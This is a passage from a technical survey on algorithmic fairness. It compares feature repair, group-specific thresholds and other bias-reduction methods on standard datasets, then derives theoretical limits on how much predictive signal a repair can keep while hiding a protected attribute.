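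| Each attribute separately | 0.50 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

Feature repair reduced utility by about one percentage point more than label flipping or resampling at two of the fairness limits that all three methods met. For combinations of attributes, it was the only one of the three to meet the limit of 0.75. "Not met" means none of the settings tried was fair enough, and Defrance and colleagues say that filling every cell would require trying many more settings. Still, a complete repair of all the features should have brought every group's rate close to the average. It didn't, which suggests that the repair left group information behind, perhaps in ties or combinations of features, or that the test records weren't repaired.

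Thresholds were the best of the four methods for yes-or-no decisions, but they did badly when the model had to produce a score for someone to interpret. Their AUC fell to between 68% and 70%, from 81.2% without treatment, while feature repair kept 78.8% at one of the limits for combinations of attributes. An organisation whose staff see the scores could therefore reasonably prefer repair.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that adjusting predictions usually worked better than changing data. Besides repair and reweighing, described earlier, they tested two methods that adjust predictions. One reverses decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group, and the other changes predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise error rates. They used three kinds of classifier on Adult, COMPAS, census records from Utah and an artificial dataset. By their combined score, the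 better of the two prediction-adjusting methods beat the best data-changing method in 73% of 11,088 matched comparisons.

The average difference in score was only 0.02, however, and the test left out a third method of adjusting predictions that had given less consistent results. The noise in the synthetic training records may also do more damage to methods that work on the data than to methods that work on predictions. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also describe preprocessing as a change to the training data and test every model on real held-out records. If they didn't repair those records, theory would predict the repair's poor result.

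The same problem affects *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a way of correcting labels that conflict with the predictions of an ensemble of classifiers, giving priority to changes that make the groups' base rates more equal. The paper compares this method with feature repair, massaging, resampling and dropping features related to S, on data about fraudulent bank account applications, with age (50 and over, or younger) as the protected attribute. The researchers simulated discrimination by changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in the older group, then tested the models against the correct labels.

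Label correction and resampling gave the most equal predictions but slightly reduced the share of fraud detected. Massaging produced a demographic parity ratio of zero, because everyone in the 1% that the model flagged came from one group. Feature repair made no difference, because the features were already independent of S. Before adding the errors, the researchers had shuffled the age column and confirmed that classifiers could then predict age no better than chance. By the independence argument, only models that received age itself could treat the age groups unequally beyond chance differences. The experiment shows that feature repair can't correct biased labels for a model that uses S, but it provides no evidence about removing proxies.

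Evidence from working public services also favours thresholds, although it doesn't cover feature repair. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) studied four tasks in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people.

| Task | Cases | Features | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 61,192 | 3,465 | 500 |
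| Housing safety inspections, California | 4,593 | 1,657 | 500 |
| Support for pupils likely to drop out, El Salvador | 801,242 | 220 | 10,000 |
| Help for school crowdfunding projects, United States | 210,310 | 319 | 1,000 |

One comparison across four tasks measured utility as precision, the share of people selected who had the predicted problem, and fairness as the ratio between the groups' true positive rates. Untreated models had disparities of 30% to 100%. Removing the protected attribute reduced the disparity somewhat in two tasks, had no effect in one and increased it slightly in the other. Six ways of resampling the training data gave inconsistent results, and none produced a fair model for housing or mental health. Choosing fairer models from a large set could reduce precision by nearly half. Group-specific thresholds eliminated most of the disparities, with a negligible loss of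 precision in all four tasks.

Lamba and colleagues suggest that they found no trade-off because places were limited. When far more people need help than an organisation can serve, it can replace some high-risk people from one group with equally high-risk people from another. A lender that wants to approve every good borrower has less scope to make such swaps. Their method equalises true positive rates, whereas full feature repair aims for equal selection rates, so the two may choose different people.

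In theory, group-specific thresholds should do well. Defrance and colleagues cite work by Cruz and Hardt showing that neither changing the data nor changing the training can beat such thresholds when they are applied to the best available classifiers. Repair can at most match them, as it does in the lender's case. With the original postcodes, the lender could approve all 60 disadvantaged southerners, 90 of the 240 disadvantaged northerners and 150 of the 240 advantaged southerners. Half of each group would get a loan and 57% of the decisions would be right, the same as with the repaired postcodes.

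Thresholds are therefore usually the better choice for an organisation that makes one kind of decision and is allowed to use each person's S. They do not help someone who publishes data for others, because recipients can ignore the thresholds. Feature repair was designed for this second situation, and none of these comparisons tests it.

### Weaknesses of the usual datasets

The rankings come largely from a few datasets, some of them small. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) finds that researchers use Adult and German credit more than any other datasets. German credit's 1,000 records are too few for most comparisons. If a third of them are used for testing, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. If 60 of the people tested are in the younger group and the model approves 70% of them, the margin of error on that approval rate is about 12 points.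 *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016) calls the dataset too small to support a significant conclusion and includes it only for comparison with earlier work. Ricci is even smaller, with 118 firefighters. A test set of a third of them has 39 people, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 2.6 points.

Repeating an experiment over many splits shows how unstable a result is, but it can't make up for a small dataset. Every split reuses the same people, so the average still reflects whatever was unusual about them.

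Adult, COMPAS and German credit have weaknesses besides size. Simson and colleagues list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among the datasets' known faults. Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version of German credit in 2019. Simson and colleagues' own collection is much broader, but nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States.

Experiments that name the same dataset may not use the same records. Calmon and colleagues used 7,214 records from COMPAS, Friedler and colleagues 6,167, Zheng and colleagues 6,130, Oldfield and colleagues 5,278, and Angelozzi and Arcolezi 5,050. They filtered the data differently and kept different features, so their accuracy figures can't be compared. Simson and colleagues' software addresses this by fixing how each dataset is prepared and split. They also propose smaller collections, of 5 or 22 test cases, chosen so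 that the effects of fairness methods vary as much as possible across cases. A new repair that did well on such a collection would have stronger support than one that did well on Adult, COMPAS and German credit.

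## Theoretical limits on removing proxies while keeping predictive signal

Theorems can show how much accuracy any method must lose, whereas experiments show only how much particular methods lost on particular datasets. The simplest of these theorems requires only the groups' base rates.

### The errors that different base rates force

Suppose a model approves the same share q of both groups. Let r₀ and r₁ be the groups' base rates and e₀ and e₁ the model's error rates in them. Wrong approvals push a group's approval rate above its base rate and wrong refusals push it below, so the two rates can't differ by more than the group's error rate. In symbols, |q − r_s| ≤ e_s. Adding the two groups together gives

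e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − r₀| + |q − r₁| ≥ |r₁ − r₀|.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound for every choice of features and every model, so the bound applies to any complete repair.

The lender's base rates are 40% and 60%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 20%. A model given everyone's race and future repayment could reach this limit. It would approve every repayer in both groups, plus a third of the defaulters in the disadvantaged group. Both approval rates would be 60%, with error rates of 0% in the advantaged group and 20% in the disadvantaged group.

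The bound applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, so it gives both groups equal weight. The overall error is lowest when all the required mistakes fall on the smaller group, so it is at least that group's share of the records times the gap in base rates. In the version of the Adult dataset that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, and women make up 32.7% of the records. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.197, and the overall error must be at least 0.327 × 0.197, or about 6.4%. If women were only 1% of the records, the lower limit on overall error would be 0.2%, even though the model might be wrong about a fifth of the women.

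When a repair is incomplete, the groups' approval rates can differ by up to d, the total variation distance between their altered features. The bound then becomes

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r₁ − r₀| − d.

On Adult, a remaining distance d of 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.197 to 0.097. The limit disappears once d reaches 0.197, because a perfect predictor's approval rates differ between the groups by that amount.

In practice, models make far more mistakes than these limits require. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on the Adult dataset alongside an adversary trained to predict sex from the networks' internal features, and gave the adversary increasing weight.

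| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 2.8 points |

Even without the adversary, the error rates added up to 0.275, well above 0.197. Closing most of the gap raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. This is possible because when a model gives many people a probability near 50%, reversing some of those decisions adds few mistakes. If someone has a 52% chance of a high income, predicting a low one is wrong only slightly more often than predicting a high one.

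The adversary barely narrowed the gap between the groups' error rates, which was 11.5 points without it and between 10.6 and 11.6 points with it. Zhao and Gordon prove that making the groups' features similar brings the groups' error rates closer together if the labels are predictable and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. They attribute the weak result on the Adult dataset to noise in the labels and differences between the groups' best rules.

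Parity can substantially increase error even when a model's original error rates add up to more than the minimum. The lender's added up to 0.67, more than three times the minimum, but equalising its approval rates still raised the overall error from 33% to 43%.

### How the cost depends on which people the features identify

What matters is whether the features that reveal the group are also the ones that predict the label. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, make this precise. Let η(x) be the probability that someone with features x has a positive label, and σ(x) the probability that they belong to the advantaged group. If the groups are equally large and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the best compromise between accuracy and equal approval rates is to approve a person when

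η(x) − ½ > μ (σ(x) − ½),

where μ is the weight on equality. People whose features suggest the advantaged group face a higher cut-off, and the others a lower one. If the model can use S directly, the rule reduces to one fixed cut-off for each group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several protected attributes, again with cut-offs that vary from person to person.

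Moving the cut-offs reduces accuracy only through the decisions it changes. Each changed decision adds 2|η(x) − ½| to the expected number of errors, where η(x) is the person's probability of repaying. The lender has to change 30% of its decisions, all for people whose probability of repaying is one third or two thirds, so its error rate rises by 0.3 × 2 × ⅙, or 10 percentage points. If those probabilities were 45% or 55%, the same number of changes would raise it by only 3 points.

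Parity can be achieved without losing predictive signal. Suppose postcode reveals race but has nothing to do with repayment, while income predicts repayment and is unrelated to race and postcode. Scrambling the postcodes then hides race without making repayment harder to predict.

Menon and Williamson illustrate the range between these cases with a feature spread evenly from −1 to 1. The label is positive above 0, and people above a point t belong to the advantaged group. At t = 0 the label and the group coincide, so any classifier with equal approval rates for both groups has an error of 50%. The minimum error is about 17% at t = 0.5 and about 6% at t = 0.8. It falls partly because the advantaged group shrinks as t rises.

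They also prove that a limit on the gap in approval rates doesn't reduce accuracy unless it is stricter than what the most accurate model already achieves. Beyond that point, each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Khodadadian and colleagues find the same pattern for repairs applied to the inputs of a fixed model, where each extra unit of permitted error produces a smaller gain in equality. An organisation that stops short of full parity can therefore avoid the part of the correction that reduces accuracy most.

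### How much information can survive

Error rates depend on a cut-off, but information theory gives a limit that doesn't. The entropy of the label,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

measures in bits how uncertain Y is. It is 1 when both labels are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. H(Y|S) is the average uncertainty that remains once the group is known, and the difference between the two is the mutual information I(Y;S).

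If the altered features X̃ are independent of S, then

I(Y;X̃) ≤ I(X̃;S) + I(Y;X̃|S) = I(Y;X̃|S) ≤ H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(Y;S).

If the altered features X̃ are independent of group membership S, the information they carry about the label Y is bounded by I(X̃;Y) ≤ I(X̃;Y,S) = I(X̃;S) + I(X̃;Y|S) = I(X̃;Y|S) ≤ H(Y|S). The first step holds because X̃ can't reveal more about Y alone than about Y and S together. The term I(X̃;S) is zero by independence. The last inequality holds because X̃ can't remove more uncertainty about Y than remains once S is known. Since H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(Y;S), the altered features must leave out at least as much information about the label as group membership provides.

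The limit, H(Y|S), equals H(Y) when the group S is independent of the label Y, so a good enough repair need not lose any predictive information. If the label is the same as the group, H(Y|S) is zero and the repaired features can't help predict the label.

Most cases lie in between, and there the limit is usually higher than features can reach. Half the lender's borrowers repaid, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing a borrower's race reduces this only to 0.971 bits. Features that hide race could reach this limit only if they predicted repayment almost perfectly.

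Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, work out the exact maximum when the original features determine both the label and the group:

H(Y) − |r₁ − r₀| H(S).

For the lender's base rates this is 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 bits. A single new feature with three values would achieve it. The feature marks 40% of each group "yes", all of them repayers, and 40% "no", all of them defaulters. It marks the remaining 20% "unclear", and they are all repayers in the advantaged group and all defaulters in the other. The feature has the same distribution in both groups and determines the label for 80% of people.

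In real data, the features don't fully determine the label. A repair that doesn't use the label can't add information about it, so a tighter limit is I(Y;X|S), the information that the original features carry about the label within the groups. The table compares all three limits for the lender's data with two of the repairs described earlier.

| Quantity | Bits about repayment |
|---|---|
| Limit H(Y\|S) | 0.971 |
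| Exact limit if the features determined race and repayment | 0.800 |
| Original postcode | 0.082 |
| Limit I(Y;X\|S) | 0.053 |
| Quantile repair with ties broken at random | 0.033 |
| Moving randomly chosen people between the two postcodes | 0.013 |

Both repairs lead to decisions that are right 57% of the time, but quantile repair keeps about two and a half times as much information. It separates the 40% of borrowers for whom the postcode is still informative from the 60% for whom it isn't, which would benefit someone who needs probabilities and not just decisions.

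If the features predict the label only because they reveal the group, the limit I(Y;X|S) is zero, and a full repair removes all useful signal, no matter how uncertain the label remains within each group.

The quantity |r₁ − r₀| H(S) is a lower limit on the total uncertainty that remains after repair, much of which may have been there already. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that it is an extra loss even when the features are noisy, but the lender's data contradict this. The lender's uncertainty about repayment rises from 0.918 bits with the original postcode to 0.967 bits after quantile repair, an increase of 0.05 bits rather than the 0.2 bits that the footnote implies.

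The reverse problem is to keep all the information about the label while revealing as little as possible about the group. The minimum that must be revealed is I(Y;S), the mutual information between the label Y and the group S, which is 0.029 bits for the lender. Publishing only the label achieves this minimum. But even this small amount is compatible with approval rates of 40% and 60% for the two groups, which give a disparate impact ratio of 0.67.

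### The exact cost for numerical predictions

For predictions of a number, such as a salary, the minimum cost of parity has an exact formula. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, found it independently. Let f\*(X, S) be the most accurate prediction from the features and the group, and P_s the distribution of these predictions in group s. Making predictions independent of S adds at least

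min over Q of [ π₀W²(P₀, Q) + π₁W²(P₁, Q) ]

to the average squared error, where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. The best common distribution Q is the barycentre of the two groups' predictions.

The argument has four steps.

1. Moving a prediction from f\* to g adds (f\* − g)² to the expected squared error, because the remaining error in f\* averages zero for people with the same features and group.
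2. If g is independent of S, its values have a single distribution Q in both groups. Pairing each person's f\* with their g is then a transport plan from P_s to Q.
3. No plan from P_s to Q can have an average squared distance below W²(P_s, Q).
4. Replacing each prediction with the barycentre's value at the same rank reaches the minimum.

Suppose two equally large groups have predictions that differ only by a shift of 10. A person in the lower group with a prediction of 50 has the same rank within their group as a person in the higher group with a prediction of 60, so both receive 55. Every prediction moves by 5, and the added squared error is 25. If the lower group made up 10% of the population, the added squared error would be only 9, by the two-group formula derived earlier, π₀π₁W².

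Differences in spread also add to the error. Treated as predictions for two groups of equal size, the invented SAT scores from the section on quantile matching have means 150 points apart and standard deviations 50 points apart. The added mean squared error is ¼ (150² + 50²) = 6,250, of which 5,625 comes from the difference in means. Zhao and colleagues' corresponding limit for regression depends only on the correlation between S and Y, so it includes just the 5,625.

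A model trained on fully repaired features makes predictions that are independent of S, so it can't avoid this added error. This minimum complements the upper bound on added error in the section on optimal transport. A repair designed for one known label could reach the minimum by publishing the fair prediction as its only column. A repair designed without a label generally can't, because there is no way to tell which differences matter for prediction.

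The formula requires that predictions have no ties, or that ties are broken at random. Le Gouic and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly give the loss in accuracy for yes-or-no decisions. For those, it applies to the scores before the cut-off.

Chzhen and colleagues turn the fourth step into a procedure that corrects an existing model using unlabeled records. They show that, for any model, the largest difference across all cut-offs between the groups' shares of predictions below the cut-off is at most 6/√(N + 1) in expectation, where N is the number of unlabeled records in the smaller group. When N is 10,000, the bound is 6 percentage points.

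### Partial parity and models that don't see the group

Removing only part of a difference between groups sacrifices much less accuracy than removing all of it. In the example with a shift of 10, halving the shift moves every prediction by 2.5 and adds 6.25 to the mean squared error, a quarter of what removing the whole shift adds. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows that moving predictions part of the way like this is the best compromise if the penalty for inequality is the squared Wasserstein distance. As with partial repair of features, the remaining difference may still reveal the group.

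With a total variation penalty, the method instead pairs people across the groups and gives both members of a pair the same prediction if the loss from closing the gap between them is smaller than the penalty. Everyone else keeps their original prediction. The choice of penalty determines whether many people receive a small correction or some receive a complete one.

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) relaxes parity in another way, requiring the groups' predictions to match only beyond a chosen level. This would suit an employer who interviews only the highest-scoring applicants. The solution again uses a barycentre.

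The formula in the previous subsection assumes that the model knows each person's group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* also summarises an exact result by Divol and Gaucher for models that don't. The best fair prediction then depends on two numbers for each person. One is the most accurate prediction from the features, and the other is

Δ(x) = P(S = 1 | x)/π₁ − P(S = 0 | x)/π₀,

which is positive when the features are more common in the advantaged group. Moving a prediction from h to y has a transport cost of (h − y)²/|Δ(x)|. Changes are therefore cheapest where the features reveal the group most clearly, since those changes do most to equalise the groups. People whose features are equally common in both groups keep their original predictions.

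Parity can reduce accuracy considerably more when the lender doesn't know each person's group. The lender's most accurate repayment probabilities, one third and two thirds, have an average squared error of 0.222. With race available, parity raises the error to 0.239. Without race, the lender can achieve parity only by giving everyone a probability of one half, which raises the error to 0.25. Guessing each person's group fails here, as it did for repaired records. In the paper's illustration, guessing left the original gap between the groups in place.

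Both penalties extend to this setting. The solution again comes from a transport problem, whose cost depends on each person's two numbers. This avoids the grid searches and extra neural networks of earlier methods.

Requiring parity within each level of an underlying ability can reduce accuracy more than requiring demographic parity overall. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each has high ability. One group's predictions are 10 higher than the other's at high ability and 10 lower at low ability. The overall distributions could then be identical, so demographic parity would add no error, but parity at each level would add 25 to the mean squared error. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the best predictor in this stricter setting uses a separate barycentre at each level. This predictor is also harder to estimate from data. Their bound on the remaining inequality shrinks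 roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so reducing the bound tenfold takes about a thousand times as much data.

### New populations

All the limits so far concern a single population. If a repair hides S in that population, the guarantee covers every model and every label there. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) adds a bound on the gap in approval rates based on the conditional entropy H(S|X̃), alongside the earlier bound based on the balanced error rate.

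*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) shows that no fixed transformation can guarantee equal approval rates across groups for all populations, unless it gives everyone the same features. This is because any model that doesn't treat everyone alike approves some people in one group and refuses some in the other. In a population made up of only those people, one group's approval rate is 100% and the other's is zero.

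The lender's repair can fail in this way. It changes only the records of disadvantaged northerners and advantaged southerners. If the next applicants are all disadvantaged southerners and advantaged northerners, it changes nothing, and a model that approves applicants recorded as southerners accepts all the disadvantaged applicants and none of the advantaged ones.

Such a population is extreme, and smaller changes do less damage. If the feature distribution in group s changes by a total variation distance of δ_s, the group's approval rate changes by at most δ_s under a fixed repair and model. After a full repair, the gap between the two groups' approval rates is therefore at most δ₀ + δ₁. If both distances are 0.03, the gap is at most 6 percentage points. This bound is useful for a model with a high approval rate, but not for one that approves 5% of applicants.

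Lechner and colleagues overstate the problem in one example, where they argue that a change in the ratio of group sizes undermines demographic parity. They imagine a repair designed on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 and 37 applicants. Demographic parity compares approval rates within the groups, so if each group's features keep the same distribution, those rates stay equal apart from chance, however many people apply from each group.

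### New tasks

Equalised odds, unlike demographic parity, depends on the label, so a guarantee for one task may not hold for another, even in the same population.

Suppose 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group repay, and half the repayers in each group do so early. A perfect prediction of repayment satisfies equalised odds for repayment. If someone uses it to predict early repayment, it wrongly approves the people who repay on time but not early. These people make up 20 of every 80 disadvantaged people who don't repay early and 30 of every 70 advantaged ones, so the false positive rates are 25% and 43%.

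Lechner and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If two different labels in the same population include at least one with unequal base rates, no transformation can allow perfect prediction of both labels and also guarantee that every model satisfies equalised odds for both. When the features predict both labels perfectly, a model for one label can serve as a model for the other, as in the example. Both uses can satisfy equalised odds only if each label has equal base rates.

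The published theorem omits one exception. If the second label is always the opposite of the first, as repayment is of default, a single column recording repayment meets every requirement whatever the base rates are. This trivial case doesn't weaken the result for tasks that are really different.

They also prove that a feature's effect on equalised odds cannot be judged without knowing which other features the model uses. Every possible model may satisfy equalised odds when it uses only one of two sets of features, yet a model that uses both sets can violate it to the largest possible degree. For a model built to be as accurate as possible, deleting the same feature can make decisions more equal or less equal, depending on which other features remain.

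### Approximate guarantees for unknown tasks

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, reply with a guarantee that covers labels the data owner has never seen. It depends on two quantities:

- α, the largest allowed total variation distance between the two groups' features, which is 0 when the features hide S completely;
- β, an upper limit on 1 minus the distance between the features of people with positive and negative labels, which is 0 when the features predict the label perfectly.

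For any model, violations of seven fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalised odds, are provably at most C × max(α, β), where the constant C depends on the measure, the base rates and the groups' sizes. Features with only eight possible values are enough to produce the exact worst case for equalised odds, so finding it becomes a linear programme with 32 unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly.

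Shen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict Lechner and colleagues' impossibility theorem, because it assumes that the population stays the same, requires only approximate equality, and covers only labels that the features predict well. The guarantee is exact only when α and β are both zero. That requires equal base rates, which are also an exception to the theorem.

When base rates differ, the guarantee can be weak. The three-valued feature that marks people "yes", "no" or "unclear" hides race completely, so α = 0, and its β is 0.2. Zhao and Gordon's bound shows that no feature that hides race completely can have a lower β with the lender's base rates. (Shen and colleagues' trade-off theorem gives a looser minimum of 0.04.) A model that approves only "yes" accepts every disadvantaged repayer but only two thirds of the advantaged ones. Even with the best possible β, the guarantee must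 therefore allow a gap of 33 percentage points in true positive rates.

Shen and colleagues argue that a high β matters less, because an organisation is unlikely to use a model that predicts badly. This argument is unconvincing for risk assessment, where modest accuracy is normal. If the best model had a balanced accuracy of 67%, roughly the accuracy of Johndrow and Lum's models on the Broward County records, β would be 0.66.

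The data owner also can't calculate β for a task without its labels, so whoever brings a new task has to measure β to know how strong the guarantee is. To make low values likely, Shen and colleagues train a network to preserve as much general information about the data as possible while hiding S. In their tests on tabular and image data, predictions of labels not used in training became fairer, and all the calculated guarantees held.
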